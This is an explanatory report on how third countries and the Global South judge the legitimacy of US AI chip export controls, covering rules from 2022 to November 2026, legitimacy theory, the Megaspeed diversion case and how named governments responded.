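# How third countries and the Global South judge the legitimacy of AI chip controls

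## What is compute denial, and what would it mean for it to be legitimate?

Advanced AI systems run on compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply in large data centres. Since 19 November 2026, a company in Brazil or Malaysia has been able to buy the most powerful of these chips only if the seller obtains a US export licence, which officials decide on case by case and may refuse or attach conditions to. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control office of the US Department of Commerce, imposes the same condition on sales to Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. The rule's stated reason is that the five countries carry a higher than normal risk of diversion, in which lawfully exported chips are passed to a buyer who is not allowed to have them. A data centre operator headquartered in the United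 States can receive the same chips in these countries without a licence, as long as the exporter reports the shipment.

Compute denial is when a supplier state blocks or rations chosen countries' or firms' access to advanced AI chips, whether they would buy the chips or use them remotely over a network. The term covers more than outright bans. Even if Washington approved every Brazilian application for chips, it would still be deciding how much computing a Brazilian firm can own. The governments affected include rich US partners such as Singapore, as well as much of the Global South, the loose political grouping of developing countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. The Global South has no single view of compute denial.

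### Why one government can ration chips

Compute suits control better than most of what goes into AI. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, repeats an argument that Sastry and colleagues made in 2024: outsiders can detect chips and count them, a supplier can keep them from a chosen buyer, and they come out of an extremely concentrated supply chain. Akimitsu, an economist at the State University of New York, then measured that concentration layer by layer with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use to judge mergers. The index adds up the squares of the market shares $s_i$:

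$$HHI = 10{,}000 \times \sum_i s_i^2$$

A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. US agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

By this measure, a government that tried to ration AI models would face a market with many competitors, since use of the leading models scores only about 1,150. Cloud computing scores 1,410. Advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into a working AI chip, scores 8,100, because TSMC of Taiwan does about 90 per cent of it and 90 squared is 8,100. Taiwan also makes 92 per cent of the most advanced logic chips. Three firms (SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States) make all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

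Chip design is somewhat less concentrated. Akimitsu puts one firm's share of AI accelerators at about 86 per cent, while Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at roughly 70 per cent. Part of the gap may come from how each source counts the chips that large cloud companies now design for themselves. The gap makes little difference to a buyer in a third country, meaning any state other than the United States and China. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* tracks Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which together account for the large majority of the world's AI compute, and all of them except Huawei are American.

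*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how states might verify an agreement on AI, concludes that no country can secretly build its own supply of frontier AI chips for now, because the factory would be too large and complex to hide. But countries can build factories openly, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that export controls lose leverage as manufacturing spreads. China already produces some notable AI chips. It also holds chokepoints further up the supply chain and, like the United States, has used its position to restrict exports. Akimitsu puts China's share of the world's primary gallium, a metal that chipmakers need, at about 99 per cent. Beijing placed gallium under export licensing in 2023 and banned its sale to the United States in 2024.

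### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Much of the chip supply chain lies outside the United States, but US law can apply even to a chip shipped directly from a Taiwanese factory to São Paulo, through the foreign direct product rule. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item falls under US export law if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it is made in a plant where an essential piece of equipment is itself such a product. An AI chip must also be of a kind on the US control list and be going to a destination or user that the rule covers.

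The rule covers so many foreign-made chips mainly because of its condition about the plant. The plant's equipment can be built in any country, as long as the specified US technology went into it, and testing machines count as essential equipment. Suppose a European firm designs a powerful AI chip, TSMC makes it, and a Malaysian firm orders it. One qualifying machine on the production line brings the sale under US law, even though no American is a party to it and the chip contains no American parts. The test has no minimum percentage of US content below which a chip is exempt.

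Whether a chip that falls under US law needs a licence depends on where it is going and who will use it. The November 2024 text covered listed groups of countries, plus companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the November 2026 rule retains a worldwide scope for the advanced-chip provision. Washington can therefore add a destination to the licence list without first extending its jurisdiction there.

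The rule dates from 1959, and for about sixty years the US government used it mostly for military goods and satellites. In 2020 the first Trump administration applied it to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. In one enforcement case, the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million over foreign-made drives it had sold to Huawei.

The simplest defence of chip controls is that a seller may choose its customers. Nobody owes Brazil an American chip, and if the controls covered only sales from American factories, the question of legitimacy would hardly come up. But the foreign direct product rule restricts whom a Taiwanese manufacturer may supply, and the licence requirement also covers transfers inside a country after the first sale. That looks more like governing than declining a sale. The defence still has some force, because American firms developed much of the technology,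 and a manufacturer that builds a factory around it today knows the legal conditions attached.

### Belief, interest and coercion

Arguments about export controls often conflate two meanings of legitimacy. Perceived legitimacy is the belief, among those subject to a rule, that its maker has the right to make it and that they ought to obey. A rule has normative legitimacy if it deserves that acceptance by standards that one can state and defend. A rule can have one without the other, since a government may denounce a fair rule because it is expensive or welcome an unfair one because it is on the favoured list. The Biden administration published a worldwide framework for chip exports in January 2025. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) found much of the framework's reasoning sound, which is a judgement about normative legitimacy,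 but warned that other nations might see the framework as coercive, which is a concern about perceived legitimacy.

Even if chip controls work, it matters whether other states see them as legitimate. The political scientist Ian Hurd gave the standard explanation in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999). States follow rules because they fear punishment, because they think compliance serves their interests, or because they believe they ought to. These motives are hard to tell apart from outside, since a customs service can inspect chip shipments with the same care whatever its ministry's motive. The difference shows when circumstances change. Coerced compliance requires someone who is watching and able to punish, and self-interested compliance lasts until a better offer arrives. Belief can outlast both, at least for a while, and takes less effort for the rule-maker to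 maintain.

Chip controls visibly rely on coercion and interest. The November 2026 rule threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower standing in the US export-control system. As for interest, Hmaidi and Chang, analysts at MERICS, a German institute that studies China, judged in *US swings boldly to block China's AI progress* (2025) that few Western allies accepted Washington's claim to supremacy in AI, but that countries would have to follow US rules until China or someone else could supply high-end chips. This was their reading of the situation, and they did not base it on a survey of governments. A survey might not help much, because a ministry with licence applications pending has good reason to sound agreeable, and one that privately accepts the American argument may find it awkward to say so at home.

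Interest and coercion are also hard to separate here. Hurd distinguishes them by whether the complying party ends up worse off than it would otherwise have been, which depends on the baseline. If a Malaysian firm never had any claim to the chips, a licence with conditions is an offer it can accept or refuse. But if the firm could otherwise have bought them freely from a willing manufacturer, Washington has taken away that access and is returning part of it with conditions. Much of the dispute over "technology denial", the charge that export controls use security as a pretext for keeping developing countries behind, is about which baseline is right.

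### What a rule would need in order to deserve acceptance

The main theories of legitimacy beyond the nation state were written for treaties, the European Union and bodies such as the World Trade Organization, so they fit one country's export law only roughly, but they still provide usable tests.

One basis for legitimacy is consent and voice. Fritz Scharpf, in *Governing in Europe* (1999), used the term input legitimacy for the acceptance a rule earns because those who live under it had a part in making it. Chip controls almost inevitably do badly here, since no third country has a vote in Washington. Anyone may send comments on the November 2026 rule until 19 January 2027, but it took effect two months before that deadline. A signed agreement between governments would count for more, though how much more is uncertain. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane argued in *The Legitimacy of Global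 Governance Institutions* (2006) that a weak state's consent means little when refusal would harm it too much, and a country with no other supplier of advanced chips may be in that position.

The standard of equal application comes from the lawyer Thomas Franck. In *The Power of Legitimacy among Nations* (1990), he described legitimacy as a quality of a rule that pulls states towards compliance without force. He traced it in part to coherence, which means that like cases are treated alike and exceptions follow from a principle. A list of countries can meet this standard if the US government sorts them by the risk that chips will be diverted and the evidence supports the sorting. The exemption for American-owned data centres is harder to defend. The best argument for it is that US authorities can audit and punish American companies more easily, but a Malaysian operator willing to accept the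 same audits would still need the licence.

As part of the wider demand for fair procedure, Franck also asked that rules be determinate, so that those bound by them can tell what they require. The Secretary of Commerce can add any country to the licence list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, so other governments cannot tell whether they will be added. International law allows a state to regulate conduct abroad that threatens its security, and trade treaties contain security exceptions, so the controls are not unlawful merely because they reach across borders. But a government that thinks Washington has stretched those exceptions too far has few places to complain. It cannot take the United States to the International Court of Justice without American consent, and the World Trade Organization's appeals body has been unable to function since 2019 because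 the United States blocks the appointment of its judges.

The American case is much stronger on results. Scharpf's other source of legitimacy is output, meaning a rule's success in solving problems for the people it governs. Buchanan and Keohane similarly ask whether an institution provides benefits that its feasible alternatives would not. The November 2026 rule cites the use of advanced AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and carry out cyber-attacks. If chip controls make either less likely, Brazilians and Indonesians benefit too. They benefit less if they see no threat in China having the chips, and they face delays and uncertainty that American firms in their own countries escape.

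Last, the rule-maker must be able to give a reason to those the rule binds. Buchanan and Keohane expect institutions to justify their more consequential policies in public, and regard a gross mismatch between an institution's professed aims and its conduct as a mark against it. An American official can tell a Brazilian minister that the chips would strengthen a hostile army, and the minister may dispute the facts, but saying that the US intends to stay ahead gives the minister no reason to agree. US documents often combine the two reasons. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports in a single sentence that policymakers see chips and AI as critical to economic competitiveness, national security and global leadership. The US government's conduct can make its reasons even less clear. In November 2025 it suspended for a year a rule extending its trade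 blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed firms, as part of a bargain in which China eased its curbs on rare-earth exports. A sincere security measure can become part of a trade deal, but other governments will judge for themselves how necessary it was.

A rule can fail one test of legitimacy and still be legitimate. Buchanan and Keohane deliberately set a lower standard for legitimacy than for justice, because they think people need to be able to support imperfect institutions when nothing better is achievable. Showing that chip controls are unfair is therefore not enough to show that they are illegitimate, although critics often infer illegitimacy directly from unfairness.

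### Keeping chips from a rival, or from a use

The reason for withholding compute also matters, because there are two different security arguments for doing so. The national-security argument is that a particular rival should not have compute, while the safety argument is that nobody should use it for certain dangerous purposes.

The US justified its October 2022 and October 2023 rules on national security grounds. The Bureau of Industry and Security described them as restricting China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". The same licence requirement applies to Chinese hospitals and weapons laboratories, while American companies can train any model they like on the same hardware.

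The European Union's AI Act is an example of a rule with a safety reason, though not of compute denial, because it doesn't withhold chips from anyone. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk once its training passes $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and its developer then has extra duties. The same threshold applies to any company that offers its model in the European market, whether it comes from California, Hangzhou or Paris.

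In practice the two get mixed. Several of the dangers listed in the November 2026 rule, weapons of mass destruction above all, would be dangers in anyone's hands. But its new control on remote access depends on where the customer's parent company is headquartered, with an exception for running the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. Writers concerned with safety sometimes recommend denial too. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that governments keep chipmaking equipment out of jurisdictions unlikely to comply with a future verification regime, on the grounds that fewer factories are easier to monitor. An Indonesian firm that wanted such equipment could be refused it for either reason.

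A fair way to tell the two reasons apart is to ask whether the rule also binds whoever makes it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty motivated by safety, would monitor chip production in every country that joins, while the US export rules do not restrict American companies at home. A refused buyer's remedy also depends on the reason. An Indonesian data centre could answer a safety objection by letting inspectors see what it runs. If the objection is that its customers are Chinese, inspection would only confirm this, and the operator would have to find other customers.

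## What have US chip rules required of third countries?

The first US controls on AI chips, in October 2022, restricted sales to China. By November 2023 buyers in Vietnam and Saudi Arabia needed licences too, and in January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that sorted every country into one of three groups. The Trump administration dropped that rule before most of it applied, then in November 2026 issued a narrower one that names five countries. In under two years, a data centre company in Kuala Lumpur went from needing no licence to preparing for a national quota, then back to needing no licence, and then to needing one.

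The rules measure chips by total processing performance, or TPP. This is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022 and became the usual yardstick for AI compute, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

$$TPP_{H100} = 1{,}979 \times 8 \approx 15{,}800$$

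The H100 runs half as fast on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same for both. Dividing a legal limit in TPP by 15,800 converts it into H100s. The 2025 rule set a quota of 790 million TPP for most countries, which equals 50,000 H100s.

| What the limit applied to | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders outside the 2025 quotas, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | about 1,700 |
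| Orders from favoured countries that needed advance paperwork in Washington (2025) | 253 million | about 16,000 |
| Quota for a country in the middle group, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | about 50,000 |
| Remote computing for companies from embargoed countries (2026) | 12 million | about 760 |

### October 2023: licences beyond China

The 2022 rule had two weaknesses. It defined a restricted chip partly by how fast the chip exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower connections and much the same computing power. Chinese companies could also order restricted chips through subsidiaries abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November 2023, addressed both weaknesses. It dropped the connection-speed test and set the main limit at 4,800 TPP, less than a third of an H100's.

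The bureau also extended the licence requirement to more than forty countries besides China. It used three existing country groups in US export law, none of them drawn up with AI in mind. D:1 was a national-security list that then included Vietnam and Kazakhstan, D:4 was a missile-technology list that included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and D:5 covered countries under a US arms embargo. The stated policy for D:1 and D:4 was to presume approval unless the buyer or its parent came from an embargoed country or Macau, but an official still had to give that approval.

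The change with the widest reach was based on ownership. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a trade-law briefing by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, explains that the bureau began to require a licence for sales anywhere in the world if the buyer's headquarters was in one of the embargoed countries or Macau. Malaysia was on none of the lists, so a Malaysian-owned company could still buy without a licence, but a company in Malaysia with a parent in Shenzhen could not. Sellers therefore had to find out who owned each customer.

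This was a light burden for most third countries. A test of who owns the buyer follows fairly directly from the bureau's stated purpose of slowing China's military modernisation. The older country lists fit that purpose less well, because a missile-technology list is at best a rough guide to where chips might be diverted.

### January 2025: a quota for most of the world

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send advanced chips to any buyer in any country, with exceptions for some buyers.

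Eighteen countries and territories got the widest exception: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies headquartered there could buy chips without a quota, but had to certify how they would handle them. For orders above 253 million TPP, the bureau had to receive the certification before the first shipment, according to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells on JD Supra.

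At the other end, the existing near-ban continued for arms-embargoed countries and Macau. The remaining countries fell in the middle, including India, Brazil, Kenya, Singapore, Israel, Switzerland and Poland. Each middle country could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s in total from 2025 to 2027, and applications beyond that faced a policy of denial. A government that signed an agreement with Washington on security and export controls could double its quota.

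Fifty thousand H100s was far more than most of these countries had, but only half the size of a single cluster that the American company xAI had already built in Memphis. A middle country could therefore run many AI services under its quota, but it would have struggled to train a frontier model. The bureau intended this because it wanted the largest training clusters to be in places with a comparatively low risk of diversion or misuse.

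There were two main ways round the quota, which Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* sets out. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year did not count, which would have covered most universities and hospitals. Larger buyers could apply to become validated end users, companies that the US government vets in advance and that accept security conditions in return for easier access. The rule had two versions of this status:

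- A *universal* validated end user had its headquarters in the United States or a favoured country. It could build data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed group, but could put no more than 7 per cent of its AI compute in any one middle country and no more than a quarter outside the favoured group.
- A *national* validated end user could come from a middle country. The White House put its ceiling at about 320,000 H100s over two years.

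A vetted Brazilian company could have obtained more than six times as much compute as the rest of Brazil would have shared. The quota gave companies a strong incentive to accept American vetting, and published rules let those that did so obtain a very large amount of compute.

The bureau also put model weights under export control for the first time. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model. The control covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, unless their developers had published the weights. An American developer would have needed permission to keep such a model on a server in India, but people in India could still have used it over the internet from a server elsewhere.

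The bureau justified a worldwide requirement by arguing that chips or models sent to any foreign destination carried some risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer was vetted and the country was an ally with sound export controls. It cited credible open-source reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in a range of uncontrolled countries. It reasoned that if Washington restricted exports to one country, the next buyer could use another, so only a worldwide rule would end this. The bureau also accepted that the world would lose much of the benefit of AI, in areas such as drug research, climate modelling and personal tutoring, unless trustworthy companies outside the United States could get large numbers of chips.

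A third reason was American leadership. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind all these rules, national security "requires that the United States maintain its leadership" in science and technology. The diffusion rule openly applied this reasoning. The bureau wanted American developers to be able to build large clusters abroad because their leadership might depend on doing so.

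### May 2025: no quotas, and a warning about Huawei

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the diffusion rule. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, and that the bureau would not enforce it in the meantime. Steptoe's *Trump administration charts new path on AI export controls* reports the administration's complaint that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged US diplomatic relations. Chip companies and several partner governments had been protesting since January.

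The announcement freed the middle countries from their quotas, but it came with new guidance relevant to any of them considering buying elsewhere. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three documents. One, a policy statement on chips used to train AI models, warned that a licence might be necessary when the training would serve weapons or military intelligence in an embargoed country. Another advised exporters on how to spot diversion. The third covered Chinese AI chips, particularly Huawei's Ascend series.

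The third document relied on General Prohibition 10, which has long barred anyone from buying, selling, financing or using an item they know to be the product of an export violation. The bureau reasoned that Huawei had very probably designed its Ascend chips with American software, or had them made on equipment derived from American technology. In either case, making them for Huawei would have required a US licence. If nobody obtained one, the chips came from a violation, and a telecoms company in Malaysia or Saudi Arabia that installed them could be committing another.

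The bureau first said in a press release that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world was a violation. Within days it revised the release to refer more cautiously to the risks of using them, but its legal theory did not change. Buyers in third countries now had to consider US law whether they bought American chips or the main alternative. The United States argues that Huawei unlawfully obtained the means to make the chips, and that letting others buy them freely would reward it.

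### May 2026: what about Chinese subsidiaries?

For a year and a half after the announcement, the diffusion rule stayed on the books but was not enforced. The 2023 requirement to get a licence for Chinese-owned buyers abroad was originally separate, but the diffusion rule had moved it, for the most powerful chips, into the new worldwide licence requirement. When the bureau stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, it was unclear whether the 2023 requirement still applied to those chips.

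On 31 May 2026 the bureau responded to sellers' questions. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia still needed a licence, as it had since November 2023. The bureau told bona fide data centre operators that, "until further notice", they need not stop using or servicing chips already in place.

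China's commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls. The bureau regarded the guidance as a clarification, as did trade lawyers cited in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026). According to Quartz (2026), the practical question was whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia had been able to get high-end chips in the meantime. A customs officer or regulator there who wanted to help could not have settled the point from the published text. The episode counts against the United States on Franck's test of whether a rule makes clear what it requires, whatever one thinks of the underlying restriction.

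US policy towards China also changed in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case approval of some chips for China, up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same total processing performance (TPP). The change made it harder to explain to a Malaysian company why it should lose business to keep chips of this class out of China. Washington could answer that selling such chips openly, under conditions it has set, is different from losing track of them in a third country.

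### November 2026: five named countries

The interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 has two main parts, and they work differently. One is about where chips go and the other is about whom they serve. (Its text refers to "super intelligence" where earlier rules had "artificial intelligence", because a presidential order now requires the term.)

The first part restores the licence requirement for the older D:1, D:4 and D:5 lists and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The exclusion for American buyers in the five added countries also covers local subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is American. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that this exclusion requires a monthly filing. The Gulf states have negotiated access separately, and the Bureau of Industry and Security had eased its controls on the United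 Arab Emirates that July.

Local chip designers face an extra obstacle. Factories and packaging plants that handle advanced chips must presume that a chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster notes that the new rule leaves fewer ways to show this when the designer, or its ultimate parent, is in one of the affected locations. A Taiwanese manufacturer could therefore ask a Singaporean designer of non-AI processors for more proof than it would ask of a competitor in California.

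The new system is much lighter than the diffusion rule for most of the world. India, Mexico, Poland and Kenya have no quota and need no licence for ordinary purchases. The effect on the five is harder to judge. Brazil's 2025 quota would have limited purchases, but a ministry or an investor could have planned around it. Case-by-case licensing has no fixed limit, so Brazilian companies could end up with far more or far fewer than 50,000 H100s, depending on how quickly approvals come.

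### Renting a chip is now like importing one

The second part of the rule closes a gap that US officials had left open for years. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), another law-firm briefing, traces the gap to a January 2009 opinion in which the bureau concluded that providing computing power over a network was not an export. The bureau repeated this position in 2014. A Chinese company that could not import an H100 could therefore lawfully rent ten thousand of them in Malaysia.

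Congress had been trying to change this by statute. A first Remote Access Security Act passed the House of Representatives in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. A revised version passed the House by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Wise, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). It would give the bureau authority over remote access itself. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported resistance from industry and from foreign governments, which were wary of such broad power over a cross-border service.

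The bureau took a narrower legal route. The November rule adds Section 744.24 to the export regulations and attaches the restriction to the chips. Anyone shipping advanced chips to a foreign data centre needs a licence if they know the centre will provide, directly or indirectly, more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or an embargoed country. This applies worldwide, to data centres in Norway and Kenya as well as Johor. The embargoed group has more than twenty members, including Sudan and Libya, but China is the only one whose companies rent much AI compute.

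The obligation continues after the shipment. A data centre that starts with only local customers and later signs a large Chinese one needs a licence at that point. One that was already serving such customers has 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". An operator cannot stay under the limit by dividing a customer's work between buildings if the buildings share resources as a single system. The only broad exemption is for recommendation systems. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's statements about earlier data centre deals contestable, which suggests that operators who thought they had been acting lawfully may have to argue that they were.

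Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s. With Nvidia's more recent B200, at roughly 36,000 TPP each, it is about 330 chips, or between four and five of the large racks in which Nvidia sells them. This is small by the standards of the industry. A customer using 760 H100s at 40 per cent of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers would perform

$$760 \times 989 \times 10^{12} \times 0.4 \times 3.15 \times 10^{7} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{24}$$

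operations in a year, where $989 \times 10^{12}$ is the chip's peak number of operations per second and $3.15 \times 10^{7}$ is the number of seconds in a year. That is just under the European Union's systemic-risk threshold of $10^{25}$. Training a model of $10^{26}$ operations, the size at which the diffusion rule began to control weights, would take more than ten years. The limit thus catches customers well below the frontier. A low limit has an obvious justification, because a Chinese company could otherwise rent a moderate amount from each of several unrelated operators and add it up. It also means that a medium-sized data centre in Thailand may need to investigate the ownership of a customer that poses little danger alone.

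This second requirement has no exclusion for American companies, so an American-owned data centre in Johor needs a licence to serve large Chinese customers, just as a Malaysian-owned one does. But export controls apply to chips that leave the United States, so on its face section 744.24 does not stop a data centre in Virginia from renting chips to the same customers. For a Malaysian operator with a Chinese client, that is probably the more important inequality.

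The rule also formally rescinds the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights, eighteen months after the bureau said it would. It took effect without prior public comment because it was issued as an interim final rule. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies, and that the Commerce Department relied on the 2018 Act to use it. Morrison Foerster advises companies to use the comment period, which ends on 19 January 2027, to contest the 12 million limit and the way it adds up linked sites. Stan (2026), in *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules*, reports that Singapore's government was in talks with US officials within a day of the announcement.

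### Diversion and the Megaspeed case

The main reason for the five-country licence is diversion, and most discussion of it concerns one company, Megaspeed. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, describes Megaspeed as a Singapore data centre business with a large site under construction at Kota Tinggi in Malaysia. US officials suspect it of passing on Nvidia chips that it should have kept. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, with some of the chips possibly ending up in China. Megaspeed has denied breaking export laws, and Singapore's investigation was still open in mid-November 2026. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, quotes a government statement that Singapore does not condone companies using their ties to the country to evade other countries' laws.

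If the allegations are true, they show how much a single buyer can matter. Even at $50,000 per chip, which allows generously for servers and networking, $12 billion would pay for 240,000 chips, nearly five times what the diffusion rule would have allowed a middle country in three years. Passing those chips to China without a licence was already illegal. The new requirement also lets officials examine the buyer before the chips leave, when refusing is easy, instead of looking for the chips afterwards. This is the best argument for requiring licences for exports to whole countries, and it holds even if their governments have done nothing wrong.

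The argument is weaker for some of the five countries than for others. Megaspeed is a reason to look closely at Singapore and Malaysia, and perhaps at neighbours where a similar business could set up, but it is not evidence about Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the risk in the five countries as "higher-than-normal" in one passage and "unacceptable" in another. A country that wanted to get off the list would need to know which standard it had to meet.

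Domestic politics also affected the timing. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), describes the Commerce Department as under pressure over claims that it had ignored chip smuggling, and notes that the rule came out as President Trump set off to meet President Xi Jinping. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats were seeking records of how officials had handled the investigation. The bureau also stated, very unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. The concern about diversion may still be sincere, since a scandal can draw attention to a real problem, but these pressures help to explain why five governments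 had no chance to comment before learning of a major change to their access.

The administration wants to protect security and also to have other countries adopt American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) commits the United States to promoting that technology's worldwide use for legitimate commercial purposes. Supporters of controls see no conflict between the two aims. In testimony to the Senate banking committee in June 2026, David Feith treated export controls as a way to preserve America's technological, economic and security advantages together. The exclusion for American companies serves both aims, because it lets American chips into Indonesia while keeping them with owners whom US authorities can easily reach. An Indonesian company can rent those chips without a licence of its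 own, but if it hopes to compete with the American owner, it has to wait for the US government to approve its chip supply.

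## How did the governments placed on restricted lists respond?

Governments protested more openly against the quotas of January 2025 than against the licence requirement of November 2026. The quotas never applied, while the licence requirement took effect three days after it was announced. The loudest complaints in 2025 came from Europe, where the Biden administration had ranked some allies below others. In 2026 the Trump administration named five countries as diversion risks. Four were in South-East Asia, and their ministers mostly responded by promising to stop diversion. In public they questioned how the rule would work and whom it would hurt, but not whether Washington had the right to make it.

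### January 2025: allies object to their rank

The AI Diffusion Rule put ten of the European Union's 27 members in the favoured group and gave the other seventeen a quota. On 13 January 2025, the day the White House announced the rule, European commissioners Henna Virkkunen (technology) and Maroš Šefčovič (trade) issued a joint statement of concern about the restrictions on "selected" member states. They wanted all member states to be able to buy American chips without limits, and argued that the Union was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. They had already raised the matter with the outgoing administration, so the Commission evidently had some warning but not enough influence to change the list.

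The split was a practical problem as well as a slight. Goods move freely between EU countries, but under US law, shipping chips from a German warehouse to a Polish data centre would have counted as a re-export to a country with a quota. In February 2025 the Commission announced a plan for AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. That was at least twice what a capped member state could have imported for all purposes in three years, unless its government signed an agreement with Washington. France or Germany could have hosted one without difficulty, so an American list would have influenced where Europe built its largest computers. Washington could reasonably trust some member states more than others, since each issues its own licences for sensitive exports, but it did not publish an assessment showing Poland or Portugal where they fell short.

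Poland's ministers objected to the ranking itself and pressed for a change in Washington and Brussels. Poland was spending a larger share of its national income on defence than any other NATO member, hosted thousands of American troops, and belonged to the main export-control groups. Portugal, Luxembourg and Iceland, all founding members of NATO, also had quotas. Poland had a good complaint by Franck's standard of coherence, because it belonged to the same alliance and export-control groups as Spain, which was in the favoured group. A record of diversion might have distinguished Poland from Spain, but the United States did not publicly allege one.

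Switzerland could not appeal to an alliance, and sought talks with US officials about its position. The Alps supercomputer in Lugano, which ETH Zurich runs for researchers, has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly as powerful as an H100. A second machine like it would have used over a fifth of the national quota.

India had less to fear in the short run. By the end of January 2025 its public AI programme had lined up about 18,700 processors, nearly 13,000 of them H100s, which was well within the quota. Indian officials avoided a public quarrel with Washington, and in February Donald Trump and Narendra Modi agreed in a joint statement to draw up a plan for large-scale American AI infrastructure in India. The difficulty would have come later, because the published quotas ended in 2027 and US officials would then have decided how much computing power a country of 1.4 billion people could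 import.

Malaysia also preferred talks to protest, and was mainly concerned about investment. The American cloud companies building in Johor could have applied for vetted status, which would have exempted them from the quota. The quota would therefore have mainly limited Malaysian operators and foreign ones without that status.

The Trump administration dropped the quotas two days before most companies had to obey them, so it is unknown how well any of these governments would have complied. The European Union's later conduct suggests that it would have bargained. In a joint statement with the United States in August 2025, it said it intended to buy $40 billion of American AI chips and to adopt security requirements in line with American ones. The United States agreed to try to facilitate the sales once those requirements were in place. This is close to the bargain the diffusion rule had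 offered middle countries, except that the United States was now dealing with the Union as a whole.

### November 2026: Singapore offers inspections

The five governments named in November 2026 cooperated with American investigators, bargained for better terms, protested, or hedged by staying open to Chinese investors and suppliers. They often did several of these at once.

Singapore, where Megaspeed has its headquarters, had the most reputation to protect. Two of its ministries said on 17 November that they were studying the rule and talking to affected companies and US authorities, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026). Their statement described the exclusion for American-owned companies without criticising it. The same day, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to facilitate American checks on how companies in Singapore used their chips.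 The Bureau of Industry and Security had already inspected goods and documents at Megaspeed in June 2025, four months after Singapore's police and customs began their own investigation of several companies, according to Tham's *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (2026).

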